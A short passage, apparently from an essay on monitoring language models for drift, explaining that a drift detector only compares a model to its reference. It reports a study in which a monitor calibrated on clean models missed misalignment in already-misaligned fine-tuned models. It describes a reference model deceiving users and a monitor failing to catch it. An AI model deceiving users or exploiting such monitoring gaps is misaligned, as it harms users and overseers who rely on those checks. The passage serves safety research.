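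Even a perfect drift detector would only measure how the later model differs from the reference. If the reference already deceives its users, a later version that deceives them in the same way will have the same reconstruction error. If the original dictionary misidentified legal content as French, it will continue to do so. Nghiem and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they fine-tuned models that were already misaligned. The monitor, which they had calibrated on models with a clean start, failed to detect the misalignment, and recalibration did not make it comparably reliable.
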